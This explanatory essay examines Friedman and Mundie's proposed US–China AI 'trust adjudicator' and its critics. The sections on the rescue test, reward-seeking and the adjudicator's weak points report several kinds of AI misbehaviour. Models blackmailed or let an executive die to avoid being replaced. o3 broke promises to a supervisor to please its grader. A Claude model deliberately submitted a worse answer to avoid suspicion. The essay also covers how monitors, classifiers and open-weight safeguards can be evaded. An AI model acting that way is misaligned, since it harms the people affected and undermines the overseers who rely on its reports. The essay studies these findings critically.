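# Thomas Friedman and Craig Mundie's call for a US–China AI "trust architecture"

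## What the 2025 columns argued

In September 2025 the American journalist Thomas Friedman called on the United States and China to agree on a "trust architecture" for artificial intelligence, a shared set of safeguards that would let people use AI devices only for human well-being. The two countries would keep competing to make the best AI, but both would install software in their systems to judge each action before the system carries it out. The former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie calls this layer of software a "trust adjudicator". Any other country that wanted to trade with them in AI would have to accept the same terms. *The One Danger That Should Unite the U.S. and China*, Friedman's long column for the New York Times, set out the idea most fully, but he had been developing it in print for most of a year.

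### Friedman and Mundie

Friedman joined the Times in 1981, writes on foreign affairs and has won three Pulitzer Prizes. When he writes about technology, he relies on Mundie. Mundie co-founded Alliant Computer Systems, a maker of small supercomputers, in 1982 and joined Microsoft in 1992, according to flyingpenguin's *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, a blog post hostile to both men. He became Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer. He wrote *Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* (2024) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who worked on the book until his death in 2023.

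Friedman and Mundie are friends, and Friedman writes in the September column that their conversations go back 20 years. He says that he "relied heavily on Mundie's thinking for this column" and that he considers Mundie "both a partner in forming our thesis and an expert" worth quoting. Because Mundie helped form the argument, his quotes in the column are not independent support for it. Friedman (2024), in *A Harris Presidency Is the Only Way to Stay Ahead of A.I.*, disclosed that Mundie still advised Microsoft and sat on the board of Planet Word, a museum that Friedman's wife founded. Friedman mentioned neither fact in September 2025. Mundie again supplied much of the reasoning in The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* in May 2026, which argued for cooperation on one narrower danger.

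### How the idea developed

The Harris column, an election endorsement from October 2024, already contained most of Mundie's part of the later argument. Friedman credited his "tutorials" with Mundie, who told him that humans could not oversee advanced AI "because the machines will outsmart them", so moral groundings had to be "built into every smart machine's DNA". Friedman took from *Genesis* the idea of two alignment problems, one technical (getting machines to act on human values and intentions) and one diplomatic (getting humans to act together on it). But he envisioned a coalition led by an American president. He praised work in Congress partly because it would keep the European Union and China from writing the rules without the United States.

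Two months later, in *What I Learned Most From My Trip to China*, Friedman (2024) now treated China as a negotiating partner. He proposed an updated Shanghai Communiqué, after the 1972 document in which the governments of Richard Nixon and Zhou Enlai set terms for renewing relations. He thought only the two powers could manage AI, climate change and collapsing states. He wanted them to write rules for AI that "the rest of the world must follow" and to "embed into all A.I. systems algorithms" that would block destructive use by bad actors and stop a system from turning on its builders. Friedman did not name Mundie, but the remedy is recognisably the one from October. He cited as a precedent a declaration that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had just made in Peru, affirming that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials told him that its 17 words had taken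 months to negotiate.

In March 2025 Friedman was in Beijing for the China Development Forum, where he told a group of Chinese economists about a nightmare he claimed to have had. It was 2030, and "the only thing America could sell China was soybeans", while China could sell America only soy sauce. He used the joke in a column that Xiao (2025), in *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?*, dates to 25 March. Other papers ran the column in syndication, including the Oman Observer, under the title *Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI* (2025). In it Friedman introduced the "trust" vocabulary, asking Xi and Donald Trump to build a "global architecture of trust and governance" and warning that without "common trust standards" the two countries would face "the TikTok problem on steroids". He compared the task to Soviet-American nuclear arms control in the 1970s. Mundie described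 AI as a "new species", made of silicon where humans are made of carbon, and forecast that it would probably arrive before the end of Trump's presidency.

In March, Friedman wanted AI systems to police themselves in line with "both human and machine well-being". By September, his standard was human well-being alone, although he still reported Mundie's hope for a mutually beneficial relationship with the machines.

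The best-known of the spring columns, Friedman's *I Just Saw the Future. It Was Not in America* (2025), published on 2 April, is about Huawei's research campus and Chinese manufacturing. In it, Friedman calls for a "huge effort to rebuild trust" so that Chinese firms can open joint ventures in America, but he does not mention Mundie or safeguards on AI. He returned to AI safeguards in an interview about the same trip, The Ezra Klein Show's *Tom Friedman Thinks We’re Getting China Dangerously Wrong* (2025), where he spoke of a "trusted architecture for managing AI" and, near the end, of "a trust architecture for AI". He was therefore using the name by mid-April, five months before the column that made it prominent.

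That column appeared on 2 September 2025, according to *AI's Societal Impacts* (Chaotic Confluence, 2025), a podcast episode about it. The Times added a correction the next day because Friedman had written that his "Age of Information" ended in the early 20th century instead of the 21st. An Australian reprint, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, still has the uncorrected sentence. Also on 3 September, the Times released *Tom Friedman's A.I. Nightmare* (2025), a 25-minute conversation between Friedman and the Opinion editor Bill Brink.

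The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI* reports that Mitchell, a cognitive scientist, was responding to Friedman's recent "columns", in the plural. The March and September pieces are the ones that fit, since both rely on Mundie and call for a US–China system of trust. The two examples Mitchell disputes, an AI that picked up languages by itself and chatbots with hidden agendas, match passages in the September column.

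### The chain of argument

Friedman begins by claiming that AI will be in everything. He and Mundie divide history into an Age of Tools, an Age of Information and an Age of Intelligence, and liken the three to ice, water and steam. They say intelligence is becoming a vapor that will seep into watches, toasters, cars and pacemakers, "always connected, always communicating, always collecting data". They put the present temperature at 211.9 degrees Fahrenheit, a tenth of a degree short of boiling. They offer no measurement to support this metaphor, but their later argument about trade depends on the claim that AI will be in these products.

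Friedman next argues that AI can act by itself. A hammer is a dual-use technology because its owner can use it to build a neighbor's house or to smash the house apart. Friedman calls AI "the world's first quadruple-use technology" and gives the example of a lawn-mowing robot, which its owner can send to mow his own lawn or to tear up the neighbor's. He expects that the robot will soon also be able to "decide on its own" which of these to do. The four uses are thus good and harmful uses by the human, and good and harmful uses by the machine. He places artificial superintelligence at the far end of this development. The term usually means AI more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Friedman's definition adds self-improvement: "systems smarter than any human could ever be" that can also "get smarter on their own".

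Friedman quotes a Bloomberg account of an experiment as evidence that machines may already choose harm. Researchers working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told leading AI models that an executive planned to replace them, and then that the executive lay unconscious in a server room with dangerous levels of heat and oxygen. The models could cancel the rescue alert, and more than half did, despite an instruction to cancel only false alarms. Friedman and his critics disagree about what this shows about AI outside a staged test.

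The third step in the argument is that the nuclear precedent does not simply carry over to AI. Only a handful of states had the bomb, so once the two largest saw an interest in limits, they could negotiate caps and slow the spread to others. Private companies make AI, and they answer to shareholders, customers and sometimes open-source communities, through which anyone can get it. Friedman asks readers to imagine a world in which every person owns a "nuclear bazooka", "more capable of firing itself with every update", with no doctrine of mutually assured destruction to restrain its use. The same AI that tells an illiterate Indian farmer when to plant and how much to water could also help someone else poison the region's seed. He writes that the first people to gain will be thieves, hackers, terrorists and the like, who will destabilize both countries long before the two fight each other.

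This is the strongest part of the case for cooperation. If a dangerous model can leak or spread from either country, neither government can protect itself by policing only its own firms. The argument is somewhat at odds with the rest of the column, where Friedman calls Mundie's plan an "A.I. arms control regime" and models its negotiations on the Soviet-American ones. The two are compatible if he means to borrow the diplomacy (standing working groups and reciprocal commitments) without the caps on weapons, but he does not say so explicitly.

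Friedman also argues that distrust over AI will restrict trade. In August 2020 Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban, on the ground that the app captures vast amounts of data about Americans that Beijing could use. Friedman expects the same concern to apply to every product once they all contain AI, from jet engines to power grids. He imagines that the best hip replacement in the world is Chinese, and that it learns about its owner's body and adjusts the owner's movements in real time. He would not let a surgeon implant it unless the two countries had agreed on the ethics built into it. Without such an agreement, he argues, each country would refuse the other's products, trade would shrink to goods like soybeans and soy sauce, and the world would drift into "digital autarky", with every nation confined to its own AI.

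In April, Ezra Klein had pointed out to Friedman that China keeps out the major American technology firms, that the United States keeps out China's with few exceptions, and that the two internets have already largely split. He also doubted Friedman's maxim that the two countries will rise or fall together, since great powers have often risen and declined separately. The trade argument therefore establishes an economic cost, but not that the two governments would refuse to accept it. They have accepted a smaller version of it for years.

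Friedman and Mundie therefore conclude that the two countries should practise "co-opetition". They would "compete strategically for A.I. excellence" while they "cooperate on a uniform mechanism that prevents the worst outcomes". Friedman's examples of such outcomes include deepfake warfare and autonomous systems that go rogue. He grants that neither government will be eager for constraints that might slow its industry, and cites Trump's July 2025 order speeding up permits for AI infrastructure. He replies to the hawks in both capitals that they are "the delusional ones".

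### Four phrases and a missing word

Friedman uses several expressions for what the two countries would build, and they do not mean quite the same thing.

Friedman's broadest term is "trust architecture", his own phrase for an agreement ensuring that every AI device can be "used only for humans' well-being". The "common ethical architecture", also his, comes from the passage about the hip and refers to shared values inside the devices that either nation makes. On trade, he writes of a "China-America framework of trust", under which any AI would follow "the rules of its host country", wherever it was developed. This is a much more modest requirement to obey local law, and a product could meet it in both Shanghai and Chicago while behaving quite differently in the two cities. In the passage that sets out Mundie's diplomatic plan, Friedman imagines Washington and Beijing telling everyone else,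 "We have created a zone of trusted A.I.", which describes a trading bloc with conditions of entry. Of all the trust terms, he expressly credits only "trust adjudicator" to Mundie.

Friedman never defines trust itself. Xiao, replying to the March column from Tsinghua University in Beijing, consulted Chinese and English dictionaries and defined it as credibility, predictability and reliability. Xiao judged credibility impossible to achieve amid the two powers' growing distrust, and predictability scarce under Trump.

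Friedman's September column does not use the word "verification", in either its original or corrected wording, and it proposes no way for the United States and China to check each other's compliance. Friedman does ask for "enforceable ethical guardrails". He also proposes three working groups (technical, legal and diplomatic) and gives the third the job of devising protection against countries that refuse to join, but he assigns none of them to check whether the two countries comply. In October 2024 he had gone further, saying that nations would need to agree on how to "monitor and enforce" their common values.

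Friedman concedes before presenting the plan that "It may be impossible." The machines may already be too smart for ethical controls to hold, and Americans may be too divided, among themselves and from the rest of the world, to build a shared framework with anyone. He does not include among his reasons the chance that Beijing or Washington might sign and then cheat. He adds that he and Mundie would love to hear a better idea. His doubts are hard to reconcile with the column's first paragraph, where he writes that AI will drive the two countries together and that "They will have no choice", unless that line describes what the two countries need rather than what they will do.

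## How the "trust adjudicator" would work and what it leaves unsolved

In the September column, Friedman credits Mundie with three principles. The first is that "only AI can regulate AI", because AI moves too fast and changes too unpredictably for human oversight. Friedman compares governing a fleet of autonomous drones through 20th-century institutions to asking a dog to regulate the New York Stock Exchange. The second is to put a trust adjudicator inside every AI-enabled system that the United States, China and any partners build. The third concerns the three working groups. The technical group would apply the trust evaluation across different models and platforms, the legal group would draft the laws for adopting it, and the diplomatic group would bring in other countries.

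Mundie and his co-authors had put the first principle more cautiously in *Genesis*. The book says that in diplomacy, defense "and perhaps elsewhere", some risks of AI "can be managed successfully only by AI itself" (quoted in Losey, *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, 2025). They hoped that people would accept a machine's impartiality, much as a divorcing couple accepts a mediator. But a mediator works for neither spouse, whereas somebody has to build the adjudicator, and both governments will want to know who. The book also warns against relying solely on "the supposition that machines will tame themselves" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024).

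Friedman does not specify what kind of software the adjudicator would be. In a podcast interview with Thoman, *AI Will Transform the World—But Who Decides How?*, Mundie spoke of special AIs, fine-tuned to protect human civilization from things that other AIs might otherwise logically choose to do. This suggests the adjudicator would be a trained model rather than a list of rules. He also said that "we don't currently have a solution for the trust question". Mundie does not appear to have published a technical design.

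An earlier version of the plan relied more on an institution. Lang's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that at Oxford in January 2025, Mundie listed international adjudication and "enforced non-proliferation" among the parts of his "architecture of trust", and that he expected companies and governments to submit to an adjudicating body, with AI doing much of the adjudicating. By September, the plan placed the adjudicator inside the machine itself.

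### One action, step by step

Suppose the owner of a robot mower tells it to tear up his neighbor's lawn. Before starting its motors, the robot sends the planned act to the adjudicator. The adjudicator checks it against what Friedman calls positive law, the written law of the country where the robot is. Deliberately wrecking someone else's property is illegal in both China and the United States, so the adjudicator blocks the act. It would do the same if no one had told the robot to do it, because Friedman wants the adjudicator to judge every action, "human-initiated or machine-driven".

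Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to tell a friend she is busy on Saturday, when she is really planning a surprise party for that friend. No law covers this, so the adjudicator turns to doxa, the unwritten principles. Friedman's examples are honesty, fairness, respect for human life and the golden rule. The message would be dishonest, but the golden rule probably supports sending it, since most people would like the party. Friedman does not rank the principles or name anyone the woman could appeal to.

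The party example is trivial, but the same problem would arise with anything the law doesn't address. In most legal systems, people may do whatever the law does not forbid, so a legislature that has passed no law against white lies has in effect left them to people's consciences. The adjudicator would apply a moral code wherever there is no law, which would make it stricter than the law on those matters. Where a law does exist, Friedman gives the adjudicator no moral test to apply as well, so it could allow an act that is cruel but lawful.

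It is also unclear what counts as one action. A trading program may place thousands of orders a minute, each of them legal, that together manipulate a market. An adjudicator that looked at the orders one by one would approve them all. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises a version of this problem, noting that large numbers of AI agents could learn to get around rules that regulators wrote to stop humans from manipulating markets. It adds that existing laws were not generally designed for the "micro-decisions and actions of billions of AI agents".

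### The legal layer and law-following AI

Friedman's examples of laws that every major economy shares are the bans on stealing, cheating, murder, identity theft and fraud. But as O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI is not a person. He compares telling an AI to obey the law with telling a cow to obey it, since no law currently applies to either. Someone would first have to write duties that apply to machines, or instruct the adjudicator to check whether the act would be illegal if a human did it. Even then, theft, fraud and murder all depend partly on intent, and lawyers have no settled way to establish what an AI intended.

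*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed proposal of this kind. It argues that governments should require AI agents to refuse illegal orders and not to break the law when carrying out legal ones. Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read a statute in ordinary English, search for the relevant cases and consult a lawyer when the question is hard.

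Models have improved quickly at legal reasoning. In 2022 GPT-3.5 never got above a B in law school exams, while OpenAI's o3 got several A+ grades in spring 2025, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. They also report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points above GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a standard test of legal reasoning. It is therefore more plausible than it was a few years earlier that a machine could apply positive law. But these tests measure performance on a given country's law, and a model that does well in one jurisdiction may not do well in another.

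Law-following AI is narrower in scope than Mundie's plan. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want it most in high-stakes settings such as government, and they start with core parts of constitutional and criminal law, while Mundie wants an adjudicator in everything, including toasters. The two plans also put the restraint in different places. A law-following agent would itself be strongly motivated to obey the law, whereas the adjudicator is a separate layer that stops an agent without that motivation. A separate layer can still work if the agent fails, but the agent could try to get around it.

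In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to moral principles as a constraint on AI because law comes from a small number of recognised sources, is usually more precise than a moral rule, and can be interpreted definitively by courts. None of this is true of doxa. They also argue that democratically enacted laws are more legitimate than a moral code chosen by someone else. This supports Mundie's proposal for US law but not for Chinese law, which does not come from a democratic legislature.

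The workshop's participants also worried that an adjudicator would enforce the law too completely. People dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as speed limits, and legislators often write laws expecting officials to enforce them selectively. An adjudicator in every device would enforce every law all the time, including repressive laws in countries that have them.

### Doxa and the 200 fables

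Friedman introduces doxa as "universal moral and ethical principles" and traces the word to the ancient Greek philosophers. That origin fits his definition poorly, because Plato used *doxa* for mere opinion, as opposed to knowledge. *Genesis* already contains the concept but, judging by survival8's *Strategy (Ch.8)* (2026), a blog summary of the relevant chapter, takes it from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Bourdieu used doxa for what the members of a society take for granted, which varies between societies. The summary describes a pyramid of guidance that runs from international agreements and national laws down to local customs, with no single global morality at the top. In a passage that The Washington Times quoted, Mundie and his co-authors wrote that "for each country, machines would have to learn different rules", including informal and religious ones.

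The book used doxa for the ways in which societies differ, while the column uses it for what they share. Mundie's statements in between may explain the change. The published summary of Mundie (2025), *An Interview with Craig Mundie*, from June of that year, lists three layers: positive law, natural law and doxa, which it defines as "cultural norms". Natural law is philosophers' term for moral principles that bind everyone, whatever a legislature has enacted. By September natural law had disappeared from the list and doxa had become universal. Perhaps Friedman merged the two to keep things simple, but the merger obscures a choice that the negotiators would have to make. They could treat doxa as universal, and then have to agree on its contents, or treat it as local, and accept that the adjudicator will give different verdicts in Shanghai and Chicago even where neither country has a law.

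At the Oxford event, the psychologist Christopher Summerfield asked how an AI could keep to human values without the senses and instincts through which people grasp them. Mundie replied, in Lang's account, that doxa could anchor the constraints. He thus identified what the machine would need to learn but didn't explain how it could learn it, which was Summerfield's question.

Mundie's answer to that seems to be training AI on fables. Friedman reports that about six months before the column, Mundie and some colleagues used 200 fables from two countries to train a large language model in "rudimentary moral and ethical reasoning". Friedman likens this to teaching a young child who knows nothing of legal codes. He writes that the experiment was small and that Mundie said it showed promise. Friedman doesn't name the countries or the model, or describe any test of what the model learned. Mundie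 and his colleagues don't appear to have published the design or results.

Without them, the experiment is weak evidence. A useful version would compare the trained model with the same model before training, since language models have usually been trained on many fables already. It would test both on dilemmas unlike any of the 200 stories, ideally from a third country, and check whether the model acts on the morals or only recites them. The choice of stories also matters, because not all fables teach honesty. In one of Aesop's, a fox gets a crow's cheese by flattering it.

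### Two countries, one referee

The host-country rule seems to resolve Friedman's own example, the smart hip. A Chinese-made hip in an American patient is subject to American law. If that law forbids sharing medical data without consent, the adjudicator blocks the transfer.

But the rule covers the product, and the manufacturer is still in China, where the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Suppose the patient consents to send movement data to the maker's servers so that the hip can improve, which is its main selling point. The transfer is then lawful, so the adjudicator allows it. But the adjudicator is inside the hip and can't control what the company does with the data in China, or what an official orders the company to do. The company can also send the hip a software update, and the adjudicator would have to judge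 an update that might change the adjudicator itself. People outside the United States have reason to worry too, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad.

In the second case, someone asks an AI system what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. A full answer is lawful in Chicago, but in Shanghai the authorities censor the subject, and China's 2023 rules for generative AI forbid content that the authorities regard as inciting subversion. Under the host-country rule, the same product would answer the question in Chicago and refuse in Shanghai.

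Friedman also wants the adjudicator to apply "a universal threshold for safety, ethics and human well-being". The two requirements conflict here, because under a universal threshold the answer should pass in both places or in neither. The moral layer can't resolve the conflict. Honesty is one of its universal principles, but the adjudicator applies those principles only when there is no written law, and in Shanghai there is one.

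When Friedman writes that "each nation's basic laws" would be the first filter, he may mean only the prohibitions that both countries share, such as those on murder and theft. The adjudicator would then not deal with political speech, which each government would go on controlling by other means. This narrower version is coherent and probably negotiable, but it is much less than a common ethical architecture and leaves out most of what makes Americans nervous about Chinese software.

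The idea looks better when applied to a narrower subject. Pentland, who is working with other American academics on making AI agents trustworthy in trade and finance, thinks those fields offer "a reasonably clear technical path" because centuries of international practice have produced general agreement about how they should work (*Trusted AI*, 2026). He considers aligning AI across different cultures a harder problem that should come later.

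### Errors at scale

Even with agreed rules, an adjudicator would make mistakes, and one in every device would have an enormous number of chances to make them. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems take a billion actions a day and that one in a million (1,000 a day) is harmful. Suppose also that the adjudicator catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest.

| | Actions | Blocked | Allowed |
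|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999,999,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 999,000,000 |

Each day, ten harmful acts get through and the adjudicator blocks about a million harmless ones. Only about one blocked act in a thousand is harmful. Having humans review the blocked acts would not help much, since they would have to clear about a thousand false alarms for each harmful act, and Mundie's first principle is that humans are too slow for this work. For false alarms to be as few as correct blocks, the adjudicator could wrongly block only one harmless act in a million.

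The harm from an error depends on the act being judged. Missing ten spam messages matters little, but missing ten attempts to make a pathogen could be catastrophic. Wrongly blocking an advertisement does little harm, but if the adjudicator wrongly blocks a pacemaker or a car's brakes, there is no time to appeal. Friedman's goal is "not perfection but a foundational set of enforceable ethical guardrails." That is reasonable for most products, but hard to reconcile with his image of a nuclear bazooka in every hand.

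AI companies already use a limited kind of referee called a classifier, a smaller model that reads what a user asks and what the main model answers, and stops the exchange if it looks dangerous. In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers on 10,000 machine-written attempts to trick its Claude model into giving forbidden help. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. This large improvement in safety, with few added refusals, is the best argument that something like the adjudicator could work. But the test covered only conversations about a narrow range of dangerous subjects, while the adjudicator would have to judge every kind of act. At a false alarm rate of 0.38%, the adjudicator in the example would stop 3.8 million harmless acts a day.

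The 99% figure also makes the adjudicator look safer than it would be, because harmful acts don't arrive at random and an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of slipping through, someone who makes 100 different attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. And if every device uses the same adjudicator, a trick that works on one will work on all of them.

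### Learning to please the referee

The AI systems under supervision may also adapt. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

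Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other reversed the preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so more training had made the model more responsive to the grader.

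Højmark and colleagues tested intermediate versions of o3 without safety training, so their numbers do not describe a commercial product. The results are also relevant to the adjudicator mainly if developers use its verdicts in training. Mundie presents it as a check on finished systems, and a model that has never received a reward from the adjudicator has not been directly trained to satisfy it.

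The two would be hard to keep apart in practice. A company whose products had to pass the adjudicator would test them against it, adjust the ones that failed and test again, which works much like training. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor that watches a model after release as a grader, because they think a model in the habit of pleasing graders may try to please monitors too. Their promise-breaking experiment did not test that, but they cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

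### How would either side know?

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on the laws, the doxa and an acceptable error rate, each would still need to know that the other's products contain the adjudicator, that nobody has altered it and that the rest of the system follows its decisions.

An inspector could do some of this for a single device on a bench. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a piece of software, and it changes if anyone changes the software, so the inspector can compare the device's hash with the agreed one. Some chips can also sign a statement of which software they have loaded. But the signature is only as trustworthy as the chip, which a company in one of the two countries may well have designed. Even an unaltered adjudicator gives little assurance if the device can send commands by another route or give the adjudicator false descriptions of its actions. And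 if the adjudicator is a neural network, inspectors could not rule out, even with every number in it, that its makers had trained it to approve certain acts when it receives a secret cue.

Research on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on chips and large training runs, which are much easier to check. A few factories make the most advanced chips, and a large data center uses so much power that it is difficult to hide. Inspectors could count the chips. A developer could save snapshots of a model during training, and inspectors could rerun the training between two snapshots to see whether they got the same result. These methods might let the United States and China each confirm that a company in the other country had trained a model of the size it declared. But they would not show what software a car or an artificial hip runs two years later. Counting chips in data centers would also miss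 small models that run on laptops.

The comparison with nuclear arms control is weakest on verification. The Soviet-American agreements of 1972 relied on satellites that could count missile silos, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. There is no equivalent way to check software in millions of private devices.

A host country could avoid part of the problem by installing its own adjudicator in imported products, or by testing samples before sale as regulators do with medical devices. An American regulator would then not have to trust a Chinese verdict on the hip. The regulator would need access to the hip's software and a say over every update, which the manufacturer might refuse. It could require all this as a condition of sale, without an agreement with Beijing.

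None of these checks works for models with downloadable weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Users can leave out the adjudicator if it is a separate layer, and if its principles were trained into the model, they can often remove them with a modest amount of further training. Lang reports that Mundie, at Oxford, accepted that open-source models had a place in his plan but said that some form of policing through technical controls would be necessary. Lang does not say which controls he meant. Controls on new releases would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

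## Disputes over the facts behind the argument

Few published replies criticize Friedman's AI columns by name. The most direct is *Magical Thinking on AI*, which Melanie Mitchell posted on 15 September 2025, thirteen days after the column. Later that month the Times ran an essay by Cody Delistraty that makes a similar complaint but does not mention Friedman. The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted it as *There's nothing magical in the machine* (2025).

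According to The Decoder's summary of her post, Mitchell argues that Friedman treats AI's abilities as mysterious when they come from human data and fairly simple mechanisms. She says his claims lack scientific evidence and worries that he will spread the mistake to his many readers. She also wants humans to lead the regulation of AI, the opposite of Mundie's first principle.

She later argued in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that a wrong picture of AI would matter because people regulate a technology according to their metaphor for it. People who see AI as a tool may regulate it like a medical device or a car design, while those who see it as an agent that may go "rogue" will want something more aggressive, such as limits on the computing power used for training. Friedman's main example, the smart hip, is a medical device. If it is seen as a tool, a regulator needs to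 test it before sale and the manufacturer needs to answer for what it does. Friedman wants to put a conscience in it, which the manufacturer could then blame when something goes wrong.

Delistraty adds that AI executives profit when people are awed by their products, because awe makes further investment easier to justify. This is a reason to check claims about AI's power, but it doesn't make them false.

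The weakest part of Mitchell's case, as The Decoder reports it, is her doubt that superintelligence is approaching. AI has since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with Quanta Magazine, she said she "never would've dreamed" of AI's progress and called one of those solutions creative. She still warned against projecting human qualities onto systems that talk in fluent English, a warning that doesn't depend on AI being weak.

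In a cruder objection, a 2026 blog post by flyingpenguin complains that Friedman cites no technical source except Mundie and, having called him a tutor, cannot judge what he says. The post is a polemic against a later column, and much of it lists Mundie's failed products, which have little bearing on whether he is right about AI. It is also unfair in places, such as when it marks Windows CE simply as "Dead", although Microsoft supported versions of that system for more than two decades. The complaint about sources is only slightly exaggerated if applied to the September column. Friedman also quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and a Bloomberg article there, but the translation story, the fables and the adjudicator all come from Mundie.

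### Learning to translate

Mundie says in the column that AI companies trained their early models on text that was mostly English but included other languages. He says they realized "one day" that the AI could translate, though nobody had programmed it to. Friedman calls this the "phase change" to systems that can learn and improve autonomously.

Mitchell objects that training data explains the ability. Critics disputed a similar claim in 2023, when a Google executive told the television program *60 Minutes* that a model could translate Bengali after very little prompting in the language. They pointed out that Google's paper on its PaLM model listed Bengali in the training data.

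In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou and colleagues then found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences in that data, covering at least 44 languages. The pairs were included unintentionally, because web pages often contain the same text in two languages. The researchers also trained small models with and without this material. The models without it translated considerably worse, but the difference shrank as the models got larger. So the translated pairs explain a good deal of the ability to translate, though probably less of it in large models.

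Mundie's literal claim is therefore true, and he even says that the AI absorbed the languages "through exposure". But Google Translate was already learning from translated documents in 2006, without anyone writing out the rules of German, so this was not the turning point Friedman describes. The new part was that a model picked up translation while learning to predict text in general. That is a good reason to expect models to have abilities their makers did not plan, and so to test them carefully, but it doesn't show that they improve themselves or belong to a new species.

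The proposal does not depend on this premise, because a government that wanted a safety check on AI products would want it just as much if every AI skill had an ordinary explanation.

### Scheming and the rescue test

Friedman's evidence that models are "getting better at scheming against us" is the experiment with the trapped executive. Anthropic's researchers ran it in June 2025 as part of a study of 16 models, which the law professor Salib (2025) describes in detail in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. They told each model that it was an email agent for a company, and gave it fictional emails and tools for carrying out tasks. In some versions they also gave it a goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle planned to replace the model.

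In the best-known scenario, the emails also revealed that Kyle was having an affair. Five leading models blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs. In the rescue scenario, the models canceled the alert in about 60% of runs on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. The column's "more than half" refers to the share of models rather than runs, but it does not exaggerate the result.

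Anthropic called the rescue setup "extremely contrived", according to Fortune (2025). The researchers also warned that their prompts put the important facts close together, which may have pushed the models to use all of them. They called this a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage must eventually go off.

Mitchell had explained this behavior in a column for *Science* before Friedman wrote about it. The column's Chinese translation, *人工智能聊天机器人为何会撒谎* ("Why AI chatbots lie"; Mitchell, 2025), describes models as role-players that learn from vast amounts of human writing to continue a part once a prompt has set the scene. Anthropic's prompt cast the model as "Alex", an advanced AI facing shutdown, and supplied the means of blackmail. Science fiction is full of machines that attack people to save themselves, so a model that continues the story will often write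 the threat. On this view, the model's written reasoning is what such a character would plausibly think.

Salib argues that the models were responding to the threat of replacement, because the blackmail disappeared when the researchers removed that threat. But Mitchell's role-play explanation predicts the same result, since a story without a threat has no role for a villain. Salib also points out that the models misbehaved less when they wrote that they suspected a test. This is harder for Mitchell to explain, because a model that was only acting out a story might be expected to misbehave at least as much. Role-play could still be the right explanation if training has taught models to behave well whenever a prompt looks like a safety test.

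Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, think that research on scheming was not yet rigorous enough to settle such questions. Summerfield is the psychologist who questioned Mundie at Oxford, and his co-authors also worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. They compare the field to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Researchers who loved their animals collected impressive anecdotes, until Herbert Terrace reviewed videos of his own chimp and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues ask for proper control conditions and less language about what models "want". They say they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously. Costa (2026), in *The Ghost in the Grammar*, argues that language about what models "want" affects how researchers design the tests as well as how they interpret them.

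Friedman's phrase "hidden goals" is wrong for this experiment, because in many runs the researchers had supplied the goal themselves, and the models wrote out their plans in plain English. The test shows that a model with access to an emergency system could cancel a rescue when a prompt pushed it hard enough, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen in a real office.

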